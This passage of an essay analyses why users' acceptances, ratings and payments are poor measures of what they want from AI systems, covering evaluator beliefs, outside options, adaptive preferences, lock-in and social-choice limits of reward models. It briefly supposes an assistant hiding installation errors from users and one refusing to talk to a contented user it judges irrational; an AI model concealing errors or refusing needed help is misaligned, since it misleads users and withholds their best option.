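The calculation works because users had different beliefs about the two kinds of code. If they had thought that both were correct 90% of the time, both acceptance rates would have given the first equation. Values of 1 for correct code and −3 for incorrect code would fit that equation, but so would 2 and −12. With the first pair, code is worth inserting if it has more than a 75% chance of being correct, while the second pair requires more than 86%. The developer could not learn which threshold to use from more acceptances of the same kind.

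Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Even a developer who knows exactly what evaluators believe cannot distinguish two accounts of what they want if both accounts give each report the same value, apart from a constant added to all of them. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant had set errors to be hidden. The developer can therefore learn only the average value of the two cases from the evaluators' choices, not how much people would mind the hiding.

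Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simple versions of the installation task, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary RLHF found the best behaviour in none of them. The corrected method found it in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck, because the data also fitted other answers. They also prove that when the data allow only one answer, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the result.

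Finding out what real users believe would be much harder. Beliefs vary from person to person, and someone who accepts a faulty line may have missed the bug or may not care about it. A developer could ask users how confident they are, but this would interrupt them more often. Planted errors like Clover's would show who checks suggestions, but a company that put them into customers' working code would be deceiving those customers and might damage their programs.

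Another option, which Lang and colleagues mention, is to combine many cheap judgements from people who see little with a few expensive ones from people who see everything. The developer of a coding assistant could pay experts to test a random sample of the code that users accept. Testing a few hundred cases would be enough to show that about 40% of code A was faulty, which millions of acceptances had not revealed.

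## Choices made with few alternatives or little money

People who understand what an AI service does may still accept it only because everything else they can get is worse. Suppose Ruth and Paul both talk to a chatbot about their anxiety. Ruth can also see a counsellor for free through her employer. Paul would like to see a therapist but can't afford one, so his only alternative to the chatbot is no help. The chatbot's log records their sessions in the same way, with no record of the therapist Paul couldn't afford or of a cheap local clinic that nobody has opened.

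Unlike a shopper's receipts, the log doesn't show what Paul couldn't afford, because the developer doesn't know his budget or what a therapist charges. If Paul refuses a plan that costs $20 a month, the plan may be poor, or he may need the money for food.

### How a poor alternative raises acceptance

In the logit rule for accepting or refusing an offer, the acceptance rate depends on the gap between the offer's value *u* and the outside option's value *u*₀. Suppose a session with the chatbot is worth the same to Ruth and Paul. Ruth's counsellor is just as good as the chatbot, so her gap is zero. Going without help is worse than the chatbot by 1.39/*b*, so that is Paul's gap. Their acceptance rates are

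$$\text{Ruth:}\quad \frac{1}{1 + e^{0}} = 50\% \qquad\qquad \text{Paul:}\quad \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.39}} = 80\%$$

The chatbot serves Ruth and Paul equally well, but a system that treats acceptance as satisfaction scores it higher for Paul, even though he is worse off. If *b* is 1 and a session is worth 2, going without is worth 0.61. Ruth gets 2 every evening whatever she chooses, while Paul gets 2 on four evenings out of five and 0.61 on the fifth, an average of 1.72.

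Paul's higher acceptance rate, 80%, does reflect how much difference the chatbot makes to him. If the company closed it, Ruth would lose nothing but Paul would lose 1.11 an evening, which is a good reason to keep it running. But if a free clinic as good as the chatbot opened on his street, Paul would be better off and his acceptance rate would fall to 50%, which a company that tracked acceptances would count as a failure.

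Poor alternatives also make acceptance a less sensitive measure of quality. If the company improves the chatbot by 0.5 for everyone, Ruth's acceptance rate rises by 12 percentage points and Paul's by 7. For someone whose alternatives are so bad that they already accept 99% of the time, the rate rises by only 0.4 points. If the chatbot gets worse by 0.5, that person's rate falls by only 0.6 points, so the company could let the service get much worse before their choices showed it. Training that raises the average acceptance rate will therefore get little signal from the people who most need the service.

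### When acceptance is voluntary

A company might claim that Paul uses its chatbot voluntarily, which is a stronger claim than saying he prefers it to no help at all. Lawyers and philosophers have disagreed for a century about what makes such a choice voluntary, mostly in arguments about work.

The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale thought that nearly all bargains involve coercion. Hale (1923), in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, starts with someone who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts. The buyer pays because going without or dealing with another seller seems no better than losing the five cents. A worker takes an unpleasant job for a similar reason. Property law forbids people to eat any food without its owner's consent, and owners usually want money, so an employer's threat to withhold wages is more effective the harder it is to find another job.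 In the acceptance formula, too, acceptance rises as the outside option gets worse.

On this view, Paul accepts the company's terms to escape an evening without help. The company can set those terms because the law lets it exclude people from its servers, and its power over him grows as other help becomes scarcer. But under Hale's definition, Ruth's use of the chatbot is also coerced, as is every purchase of peanuts. So is an employer who pays high wages for fear that the workers will leave. Hale accepted this, and insisted that calling an act coercive does not condemn it. The definition therefore can't separate Paul's case from Ruth's, though it draws attention to how bad each person's alternatives are and who controls them.

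In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argues that bad alternatives are not enough to make a choice involuntary. In his view, limits on a person's alternatives make the choice involuntary only if other people imposed those limits by doing something they had no right to do. Someone who would rather fly unaided can still walk voluntarily, because the limit comes from nature.

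Nozick argues that a choice can be voluntary even when other people's choices leave few alternatives, as long as those people acted within their rights. In his example, 26 women and 26 men all want to marry, and they agree on how desirable each person is. The two most desirable people marry each other, then the next two, and so on down to the least desirable pair, Z and Z′. Z and Z′ would each have preferred any of the other 25 possible partners, but those people were entitled to choose someone else, so Nozick considers their marriage voluntary. He says the same of a worker who must work or starve, provided everyone else acted voluntarily and within their rights.

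By this test, Paul uses the chatbot voluntarily if therapists are entitled to charge their fees and nobody wrongfully removed a cheaper option. If the chatbot's owner had driven a free clinic out of business by fraud, Paul's choice between the same two options would be involuntary. Whether his choice is voluntary therefore depends on how he came to have those options, which no log of his sessions contains. Knowing that it is voluntary or involuntary also doesn't tell us whether he is satisfied, as the marriage of Z and Z′ shows.

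G. A. Cohen objected that a series of legitimate transactions can still leave people with no real choice. Everyone has the right to work for no one, he writes in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), but only some people can live without working for someone else. The rest are forced to work for "some or other person or group", because their rights "are not matched by corresponding effective powers". Paul and Ruth likewise have the same right to refuse the chatbot, but only Ruth can refuse it and still get help. Cohen's phrase "some or other" also applies when several companies compete. Paul's careful choice among ten chatbots would show which one he likes best, but he could still be forced to use one of the ten.

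In *Freedom, Force and Choice*, Olsaretti (1998) rejected Nozick's appeal to rights and began to work out a different test, under which a choice is involuntary if the person makes it *because* there is no acceptable alternative. Olsaretti explains in *The Concept of Voluntariness – A Reply* that what is acceptable depends on an objective standard of well-being. Otherwise, someone who thought champagne was the only acceptable drink would count as having no choice but to drink it.

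In one of Olsaretti's examples, Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. She is free to leave because nobody stops her, but she stays involuntarily because she would die on the journey. Wendy is not free to leave her city, which is surrounded by a fence that no one can cross, but she stays voluntarily because she likes it there and would stay anyway.

For Paul, the test raises two questions. The first is whether going without help is acceptable. It may be if he is a little nervous before exams, but not if he is too anxious to leave the house. The second is whether he uses the chatbot because he has no acceptable alternative. If he uses it because he would rather type to a chatbot at three in the morning than talk to anyone, his choice is voluntary, like Wendy's, even if he has none.

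Whether a choice is voluntary also depends on what the person believes about the alternatives. In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Colburn (2008) describes a bank manager who opens the safe for a robber because she thinks his gun is loaded. The gun is empty, so she could safely have refused, but she still acts involuntarily. A severely anxious employee would be in a similar position if she used a chatbot only because she wrongly believed she would lose her job if she saw a counsellor. Colburn would count an alternative as unacceptable only if it involved serious harm to the person or to people whose well-being they treat as their own, so an option does not become unacceptable just because another is much better.

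Olsaretti's test separates the cases that seem different, but it is hard to apply. In Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, Anthony de Jasay objects that acceptability is a matter of degree, while the test requires a line between acceptable and unacceptable options. Two reasonable people could disagree about whether Paul's alternatives are acceptable. This is a serious problem for a court but less of one for a developer, who could treat Paul's acceptances as weaker evidence of approval the worse his alternatives are, without calling them involuntary.

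An involuntary choice can still be good evidence of how someone ranks the options. The bank manager surely preferred opening the safe to being shot, and Paul surely prefers the chatbot to nothing. But Paul's choice can't support the claim that he is content with the arrangement, or that the company has treated him as it should.

### Wanting less because less is available

So far Paul has gone on wanting a therapist, but after a few years he may decide that therapy is a waste of time. Jon Elster studied such changes in his 1983 chapter *Sour grapes* and called the resulting preferences adaptive. In the fable behind the title, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The fox thinks so only because it can't have them, so its opinion can hardly justify keeping them out of reach. Yet keeping them from the fox would do no harm if justice only required satisfying its wants.

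Sen applied the idea to poverty. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) retells one of his examples, from India in 1944, after the Bengal famine. Widows suffered more from malnutrition and related illness than widowers did, but only 2.5% of the widows described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 48.5% of the widowers. Sen attributed this to the women being used to much less food and poorer health. A health service guided by these answers would have treated the men first. Ratings of a chatbot could mislead its developer in the same way if people who have never had good advice are pleased with mediocre advice.

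Elster thought adaptive preferences were faulty because they form without the person noticing. Martha Nussbaum disagreed, because many unnoticed adjustments are healthy, such as giving up a childhood dream of becoming the world's best opera singer. For Nussbaum, the problem is what the person ends up wanting. She lists central capabilities, things everyone should be able to do or be, such as being healthy and safe from assault. She argues that a habitual preference to go without one of these should not count when a society decides what to provide.

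Some choices that look like adapted preferences only reflect a lack of options. Nussbaum describes Jayamma, an Indian woman who carried bricks at a kiln for less pay than the men and did not protest. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, argues that Jayamma's preferences aren't deformed. She would take a better job, but she has good reason to think nobody will offer her one, so she doesn't waste energy on anger. Baber takes the same view of the fox in the fable of the sour grapes, which would jump for the grapes if they came within reach and so has preferred them all along. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* also argues against calling forced choices adaptive preferences, as when a mother marries a financially stable man because she can't otherwise feed her daughter.

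The distinction affects what would help Paul. Suppose again that *b* is 1 and the chatbot is worth 2 to him. If he still values a therapist at 4, he would choose the therapist over the chatbot 88% of the time. If he has adapted and now values a therapist at 1, he would do so only 27% of the time. As long as he can't afford a therapist, he accepts the chatbot 80% of the time in both cases, so we can't tell from the log which is true. Even if he declined free therapy, we couldn't be sure he had adapted, because he might have tried therapy years ago and formed a sound opinion of it.

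The main objection to the idea of adaptive preferences, which comes partly from this uncertainty, is that it gives outsiders an excuse to overrule people. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that Nussbaum's approach would dismiss the views of disabled people who say their lives go well, on the grounds that they lack something on the list. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* describes a similar risk in theories that count only some desires towards well-being. The stricter a theory's conditions for counting a desire, the more often a policy based on it will override what people actually want.

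*What are Adaptive Preferences?* answers Barnes by distinguishing the claim that a preference is a bad guide to a person's own interests from the claim that it is a bad guide to what the person is owed. A widow's preference for giving her food to her children can be rational, since she cares about them and may need them to support her later. But it doesn't follow that she is entitled to less health care than a widower who complains.

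The second claim is usually enough for decisions about AI services. Paul may be right to be content with the chatbot, given what he can get. A health authority still should not cite his contentment as a reason to leave his town without therapists. But an assistant that judged his contentment irrational and refused to talk to him would take away the best option he has.

Serene Khader, a philosopher who works on development policy, proposes talking to the people concerned. According to a review of *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, her approach aims to help them achieve their own deeply held desires without denying that they can decide for themselves. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Ingrid Robeyns lists Khader's warnings that outsiders may mistake a lack of options for a state of mind, overlook a trade-off the person is making, or fail to recognise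 a good life in an unfamiliar culture. Robeyns concludes that adaptation is real, but also cites a review of the evidence in development studies that found only limited support for it. So a developer should not assume that poor users who like a product have adapted to having nothing better.

### Gaining acceptances by making alternatives worse

Paul's alternatives were poor before the chatbot existed. A company can also gain acceptances by making its users' alternatives worse, which locks the users in. Suppose a product and its alternative are each worth 2, and *b* is 1. The company can then raise the acceptance rate from 50% to 80% in two ways.

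| | Value of the product | Value of the alternative | Acceptance rate | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2.00 |
| The company improves the product | 3.39 | 2 | 80% | 3.11 |
| The company makes the alternative worse | 2 | 0.61 | 80% | 1.72 |

The acceptance rate rises by the same amount either way, but users are better off in one case and worse off in the other.

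The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group that criticises using revealed preference to measure welfare, notes that people come to need a car to get to work or a social media account to find a job, though people once managed without either. A coding assistant could have a similar effect by storing projects in a format that other editors can't open. Dependence could also develop without anyone planning it. A programmer's alternative to accepting a suggestion is usually typing the code, and someone who has relied on suggestions for two years may type code more slowly than before. They would then accept more suggestions even if the suggestions had not improved.

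Other people's acceptances can also make refusing worse. Suppose using an AI tool to polish a job application takes time and fees worth 1. An applicant who uses it when nobody else does gains 3 by standing out, for a net gain of 2. If everyone uses it, nobody stands out and each applicant loses 1. Someone who refuses when all the others accept loses 3 by looking careless. Each applicant does better by accepting, whatever the others do, so everyone accepts and ends up worse off than if the tool did not exist. Each acceptance is voluntary by Nozick's test, and it correctly shows that using the tool is better for the applicant than refusing it.

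Whether training itself would encourage lock-in depends on the reward. Cursor Tab's simplified reward scores each suggestion separately, so a suggestion gets no credit for acceptances it makes more likely months later. A reward for return visits is riskier, because it favours anything that brings people back, including a lack of alternatives. The company's decisions about prices, file formats and cancellation are probably a larger source of lock-in now, and they can raise the acceptance rate without any change to the model.

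### Finding out what else people would choose

A developer could start by asking users what they would do without the product. Paul would answer "nothing" and Ruth "see the counsellor". The developer could then compare Paul with other people who have no alternative and Ruth with others who have one, instead of assuming that the difference between 80% and 50% reflects a difference in quality. For a coding assistant, the developer might record whether the programmer has another assistant installed.

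People can only report alternatives they know about. Baber gives the example of a student who takes Spanish but would have chosen Sanskrit if they had heard of it. Users also can't say much about a service that nobody has built. The developer would also be collecting details of people's money and health that many would reasonably want to keep private.

A randomised experiment gives stronger evidence. Suppose a health charity gives half of the chatbot's users, chosen at random, a voucher for free therapy. Among those without a voucher, 80% use the chatbot on a given evening and 20% do nothing. Among those with one, 75% choose the therapist, 20% the chatbot and 5% nothing. The ratio of chatbot to nothing is still 4 to 1, as the logit rule predicts, but users with vouchers choose the therapist over the chatbot by 15 to 4. Under that rule, the therapist is better by ln(15/4)/*b*, or 1.32/*b*.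 No amount of data from users without vouchers could have shown this. Random assignment matters because people who already have therapists may be richer or more unwell than those who don't.

The experiment would still miss people who have adapted to their circumstances and need longer than the trial to change their minds. It could also only test the effect of adding alternatives, since closing a clinic to see how many of its patients turned to a chatbot would be unethical.

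Changing prices at random is easier, but the results depend on how much money people have. Suppose a month of the chatbot gives Ruth and Paul 3 units of benefit each, while a dollar is worth 0.1 units to Ruth and 0.3 to Paul, who has less money. Ruth's willingness to pay, the most she would give up for the month, is $30, and Paul's is $10. At a price of $20, Ruth subscribes and Paul refuses, although both would benefit equally. The experiment measures willingness to pay, but a developer who took this as a measure of benefit would conclude that the chatbot benefits Ruth three times as much as Paul.

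The developer could also make leaving easy, with one-step cancellation and files that open in rival products, and then see who stays. Staying is much better evidence of quality when someone could easily switch to a good alternative than when they have none. But this evidence comes mostly from people like Ruth, who have good alternatives. Even if Paul can cancel as easily as she can, his staying would show only that the chatbot is better than nothing.

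Even when a good alternative is open to everyone, earlier hardship can affect who takes it. Robeyns describes Tania Burchardt's study of people born in Britain in 1970, which found that among those able to stay in full-time education at sixteen, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. Robeyns notes that such data can reveal adaptation in a group, but that researchers cannot always remove its effects. Similarly, a developer might find that when therapy is free to all, poorer users are more likely than richer ones to keep using the chatbot. This would not show what any one of the poorer users would have wanted in easier circumstances.

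## Adding up different people's choices

Most developers train one model for many people, so even a developer who knew exactly what each user wanted would have to combine those wants. Any way of combining them gives each person some weight. If the developer doesn't choose the weights, they are determined by what is counted in the training data.

| What the total counts | Who gets the most weight | Who gets little or none |
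|---|---|---|
| People | Nobody, so the larger side wins however little it cares | Minorities with a lot at stake |
| Acceptances, refusals and reactions | Frequent users and people who like to react | Occasional users, non-users and people affected by what users do |
| Money | People who have a lot of it | Poor people, even when they would benefit more |

### Weighting by head

Suppose ten people ask a chatbot about the same medicine, and it has to give them all the same answer. Answer A is short and leaves out a side effect, while answer B explains it. Six of the users would gain 1 from A over B because they save some reading. The other four are at risk from the side effect, so A would cost them 5. If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, A wins by 60% to 40%, but its total effect compared with B is

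$$6 \times 1 - 4 \times 5 = -14$$

Each choice shows which answer a person prefers, but not by how much. If six out of ten people choose answer A, the vote is 60 to 40 regardless of how much each person gains or loses from A. For example, if each of the six gained 5 and each of the other four lost 1, the total effect would be +26.

People make more mistakes when they care less about the outcome, so their mistakes reveal a little about strength of preference, which the vote ignores. Under the logit rule with a rationality parameter *b* of 1, the six choose A 73% of the time and the four choose B 99% of the time. A then gets only 44% of all choices, so B wins. A higher *b* means people make fewer mistakes, so their choices show less about how much they care. With *b* at 3, the six choose A 95% of the time, and A wins again with 57% of all choices.

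Mistakes are not a reliable measure of intensity, however. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey how social choice theory, the mathematics of combining many people's preferences into one decision, applies to training on human feedback. They explain that groups with different total benefits can produce identical comparisons. When *b* is 1, six users who gain 1.5 from A and four who lose 3.72 would together choose A half the time, and so would ten users who don't care which answer they get. Yet A's total effect is −5.9 for the first group and zero for the second. The calculation also uses the same *b* for everyone, which the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues gives reason to doubt.

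### Reward models and the Borda count

A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each answer one score, so it treats disagreement between people as noise around a shared opinion. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the data, such as who is judging. They showed that in RLHF, a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above another option.

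An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person would choose it over another answer drawn at random. Three steps connect this score to the reward model.

1. If an answer wins more often than the reward model predicts, fitting raises its reward. If it wins less often, fitting lowers it.
2. Fitting stops when each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score.
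3. Against the same rivals, an answer with a higher reward always has a higher predicted win rate. The rewards therefore put the answers in the same order as the Borda scores.

This assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every answer whatever score fits best.

Suppose the chatbot's developer also collects comparisons with answer C, which explains the side effect badly. The six users who want a short answer rank the answers A, B, C, and the four at risk rank them B, C, A.

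| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The reward model now scores B highest, although six people in ten still prefer A to B. This is the better result for the ten users, but only by luck. If C had instead been a slightly worse copy of A, the six would have ranked the answers A, C, B, and the four would have ranked them B, A, C. A's Borda score would then be 80% and B's 40%. Nobody's opinion of A and B has changed, so the order of the two depends on which other answers the developer happened to include.

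Language models make this worse by producing many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives each answer less weight the more answers there are like it. The developer then has to decide which answers count as similar.

Data cleaning can also change the winner. Many developers replace a split vote on a pair of answers with the majority's choice, treating the minority as noise. This turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the table, A wins both of its contests and B wins one, so A ranks first again after cleaning.

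The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. This can protect a minority, as it did the four users at risk. Critics say it also rewards bland answers.

Real reward models can't give each answer whatever score fits best, because the same parameters produce all the scores. Ge and colleagues proved that a simple reward model of this kind can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the other. Such cases are rare in practice, but any ordinary voting rule would rank the preferred answer higher.

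A log of acceptances doesn't depend on rival answers in this way, but it does depend on what alternatives users have.

### How much benefit a count can lose

Social choice theorists use the term "distortion" for the worst-case loss from knowing only people's comparisons. They consider every set of benefits that could have produced the comparisons and look for the one that makes the chosen policy look worst:

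$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\substack{\text{benefits that fit}\\ \text{the comparisons}}} \; \frac{\text{best possible total benefit}}{\text{total benefit of the chosen policy}}$$

A distortion of 3 means that the policy might deliver only a third of the benefit people could have had. Each answer's benefit to each person is usually a number between 0 and 1.

If people never make mistakes, the distortion can be unlimited. Suppose six people get 0.01 from A and nothing from B, while four get nothing from A and 1 from B. A still wins by six votes to four, but it provides a total of 0.06, while B would have provided 4, about 67 times as much. Making the six people's gain smaller would raise the ratio further without changing any votes.

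If people choose by the logit rule, those six would pick almost at random because they hardly care. About three of them would choose B, which would then win by 7 to 3. This is why the known limits on distortion depend on *b*. Halpern and colleagues report the current ones, which Gölz and colleagues proved for large values of *b*:

| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model | At least about *b*, and at most a multiple of *b*² |
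| Nash learning from human feedback | At most about *b*/2 |
| The best that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person, if there are enough possible answers | About *b*/2 |

With *b* at 20, even the best method might deliver only about a tenth of the possible benefit in the worst case. These limits don't describe the average case, and methods may do much better on real preferences. The limits also depend on the convention that benefits lie between 0 and 1, which caps how much any one person can have at stake.

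Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose answers would win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other policy, instead of giving each answer a score. Sometimes that policy has to choose at random among several answers. Suppose one user ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Every answer loses to another by two to one, and any ranking would overrule a majority on at least one pair. The policy that Nash learning looks for here shows each answer a third of the time, which is an example of a maximal lottery.

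*Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (Heymann, 2025) describes a simple procedure by Brandl and Brandt for finding such a mixture. It uses an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each answer. In each round, two balls are drawn, a random user picks the better of the two answers, and the losing ball is recoloured to match the winner before both are put back. Occasionally, a ball is recoloured at random so that no answer disappears for good. Over many rounds, the average mix of colours approaches the maximal lottery. Heymann extends the method so that the mixture can depend on the information available about each user.

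When one answer beats every other by majority vote, a maximal lottery always picks it. If the ten people asking about the medicine choose carefully, it picks A, which has a total effect of −14. A method with the best worst-case guarantee can still do badly in a particular case when it uses only vote counts.

More information from each person helps distinguish indifference from strong disagreement. Ten indifferent users and ten users with strong, evenly divided views would both split 50 to 50 on a single question. If the developer asked everyone twice, the indifferent users would often change their answers, while those with strong views hardly ever would. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole distribution of preferences. The time people take to answer can also indicate how strong their preferences are.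 Behavioural logs have an advantage because they contain many choices by the same person, provided the developer records who made each one.

Even if we knew exactly how much each person benefits from an answer, we would still have to decide how to combine those benefits. An answer worth 2 to everyone has the same total benefit as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Multiplying the benefits instead of adding them favours the first answer, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

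### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings avoids all of these problems. Arrow considered rules that take any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options and produce a single collective ranking. Such a rule should have three properties:

- If everyone ranks A above B, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how each person ranks those two.
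- No one person's preferences settle the collective ranking regardless of what everyone else wants.

No rule that always produces a ranking has all three properties. The Borda count lacks the second, since answer C could reverse the order of A and B. Majority votes on each pair have all three but don't always produce a ranking, as in the example of the three users whose votes formed a cycle.

A group's preferences can still be combined, and the theorem doesn't imply that every way of doing so is equally arbitrary, though people sometimes misread it on both points. A developer can use a Borda count and choose carefully which answers to include, or use a lottery and do without a ranking. The theorem also covers only rules that work for every possible set of rankings. If each user has an ideal answer length and likes answers less the further they are from it, majority votes don't form cycles.

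Most importantly, Arrow's theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone. If a developer could measure everyone's gains and losses on one scale, adding them up would satisfy all three conditions, so the theorem doesn't rule out totals like the −14 for answer A. However, it is difficult to get those numbers from people's choices.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue from the work of Arrow and Sen that any coherent measure of a society's welfare requires collective judgements about which values to pursue, so an AI system will inevitably be misaligned with some people's values. The misalignment is clear even without a theorem, because when one answer has to serve people who want different things, some of them will get an answer they didn't want.

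### Weighting by use

A log of acceptances records each event separately, so people who use the product more count for more. Suppose the developer of a coding assistant with 100 users is choosing between terse suggestions and suggestions with explanations. Ten users see 500 suggestions a day each, and the other 90 see 20 each. The ten heavy users then supply 5,000 of the 6,800 daily records, or 74%.

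| | Terse | Explained |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users accept | 70% | 50% |
| Light users accept | 30% | 60% |
| Acceptance rate across all records | 59% | 53% |
| Average acceptance rate per person | 34% | 59% |

Training on the pooled log favours the terse style, although nine users in ten accept the explained style twice as often.

This result has some justification, because a person who sees 500 suggestions a day has 500 chances to benefit from a good style. If each suggestion matters equally, the total benefit depends on how often people use the tool, and counting each person once would give too little weight to those who rely on it most.

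But how much people use a product also depends on how well it already suits them. Some of the light users might use the assistant all day if it explained itself. If it switched to the terse style and the light users gave up on it, the developer would lose 90% of its users but see the acceptance rate rise from 59% to 70%, because only the heavy users would be left.

Reactions such as a thumbs up come from an even narrower group. Chang and colleagues cite a finding that only 1 to 3% of users leave one. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's users like a chatty tone and 6% of them leave ratings, while the other 80% prefer a plain tone and only 1% of them leave ratings. Overall, 2% of users leave ratings, but the users who like a chatty tone supply 60% of them, despite being a minority, because they are more likely to rate.

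Even when people are paid to give feedback, a minority of them may provide most of it. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, 83 paid workers took part before the team removed low-quality data, and 27 of them completed 80% of the tasks.

Some people don't appear in the log at all. It contains no refusals from people who can't use a chatbot because it works badly in their language, or from people who tried it once, disliked it and left before the developer began recording. Training gives these people no weight, though they may be the ones a better model would help most.

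Other people are affected by the system but never use it. Suppose a landlord screens applicants for a flat with an AI tool, accepting or refusing its recommendations, and the developer trains the tool on those responses. If the tool wrongly rejects a good tenant, the landlord may never find out and will probably let the flat to someone else. The rejected applicant misses out on the flat but has no way to register a refusal. Training on more data from landlords would therefore make the tool better for landlords but could make it worse for tenants.

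### Weighting by money

Companies also learn what people want from how much they pay. Unlike votes, payments show how strongly someone wants something. A person who would pay $400 for one feature and $10 for another probably cares more about the first. This comparison works only for one person at a time, since two people might pay different amounts for the same benefit.

Economists often assume that the benefit of money is logarithmic, so that a 1% rise in someone's wealth is worth the same to them whether they are rich or poor. Suppose a person has wealth *W*, and a product would give them a benefit *g*, measured on the same scale. The most they would pay, *w*, is the amount whose loss would exactly cancel that benefit:

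$$\ln W - \ln (W - w) = g \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = W\,(1 - e^{-g})$$

| Wealth | Benefit | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.01 | $199 |
| $200,000 | 0.01 | $1,990 |
| $200,000 | 0.002 | $400 |

The person with ten times the wealth would pay ten times as much for the same benefit. The richer person would pay $400 for a benefit of 0.002, while the poorer person would pay only $200 for a benefit five times as large.

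Suppose a developer has time to build only one of two features. The first would give a benefit of 0.01 to each of 1,000 people who have $20,000, and the second would give a benefit of 0.002 to each of 1,000 people who have $200,000. If the developer could charge everyone the most they would pay, the first feature would bring in $199,000 and produce a total benefit of 10, while the second would bring in about $400,000 and produce a total benefit of 2. A developer trying to maximize revenue would therefore build the second feature, even though it does a fifth as much good.

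For small benefits, *w* is close to *W* × *g*, so adding up dollars means multiplying each person's benefit by their wealth before adding. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find similar weights in a central result of economics. In a perfect market, trade continues until nobody can gain without someone else losing. The outcome maximises a weighted total of everyone's welfare. The weights depend on what people owned before they began to trade, so those who started with little get little weight.

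Money can indirectly affect whose choices shape a model, even if the reward treats every acceptance equally. A company may collect more feedback from its business customers, give paying subscribers the features that generate the most data, or judge a new version by whether subscribers renew.

### AI that serves what people spend money on

If everyone had an AI agent that did exactly what its owner wanted, nobody would need to combine people's preferences in advance. The agents would buy, sell and bargain for their owners, and the combined result would depend largely on how much each owner could spend.

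In February 2024, Barnett (2020) predicted in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a running thread on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, that if researchers solve the main technical and political problems of AI safety, AI systems will serve the "primarily selfish individual revealed preferences" of the people alive at the time. These are the preferences shown by what people spend their income on, rather than what they say is right. Barnett does not recommend this outcome and calls these preferences "a mediocre value system".

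In Barnett's example, people might decide after long reflection that it is wrong to hurt animals for food, but they buy meat now and feel little pressure to reflect. AI systems that supplied what people pay for would help produce more meat. Animals and people who aren't yet born have no money, so they count only as far as people with money care about them.

A commenter called MichaelStJules replied that spending and moral views are less separate than Barnett suggests. People also influence companies through boycotts, laws and political pressure. After campaigns, many companies have promised to buy only cage-free eggs, although shoppers buy few of them. A record of purchases would therefore miss some of what people have successfully demanded.

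Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, pointed to billionaires, who may spend about 10% of their income on altruism. Greenblatt thought that if people kept control of advanced AI, perhaps 10 to 20% of resources would be spent well and would produce most of the value. Barnett answered that the selfish 90% could cause harm that outweighed the good done by the rest, as with factory farming. Greenblatt expected such side effects to matter less over time, since the cheapest way to make meat would eventually involve no animals. Both were guessing about a distant future, and the behaviour of today's billionaires is weak evidence for either side.

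Barnett describes these preferences as those that would emerge if everyone alive received a lot of wealth, but the result depends on how that wealth is distributed. If AI multiplied everyone's wealth by 100, someone who began with $200,000 would still have ten times the weight of someone who began with $20,000. If each instead received $10 million, the richer person's weight would be only about 2% greater. So a forecast that AI will serve people's spending is incomplete without a forecast of who will have the money.

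### Changing the weights

A developer can give everyone equal weight by averaging each person's choices before averaging across people. For the coding assistant, this would change the pooled log's 59% and 53% to 34% and 59%, and the explained style would win. The developer could correct the chatbot's ratings in a similar way. Fans of chattiness are 20% of users but supply 60% of ratings, so each of their ratings would count as a third of a rating, and each rating from other users would count as two.

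Both corrections have drawbacks. If each user gets one vote, someone who has seen two suggestions counts as much as someone who has seen thousands, so a few accidental key presses could noticeably change the result. Anyone who opens ten accounts gets ten votes. The problem of the ten people and the medicine also returns, because the six who care little can outvote the four who care a lot. To correct the ratings, the developer has to know which group each user belongs to and assume that those who leave ratings have the same tastes as the rest of their group.

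Reweighting can't help people who are missing from the data, because they have no recorded choices to weight. The landlord's tool would need evidence from another source, such as a panel of tenants who judge its recommendations or a check on how the rejected applicants would have fared. The developer would then have to decide how much weight to give the tenants' judgements relative to the landlords' acceptances.

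For money, the usual correction comes from public cost-benefit analysis, in which governments compare a project's gains and losses in money. Some analysts multiply each person's gains and losses by a distributional weight that is larger for poorer people:

$$\text{weight} = \left( \frac{\text{reference wealth}}{\text{person's wealth}} \right)^{\varepsilon}$$

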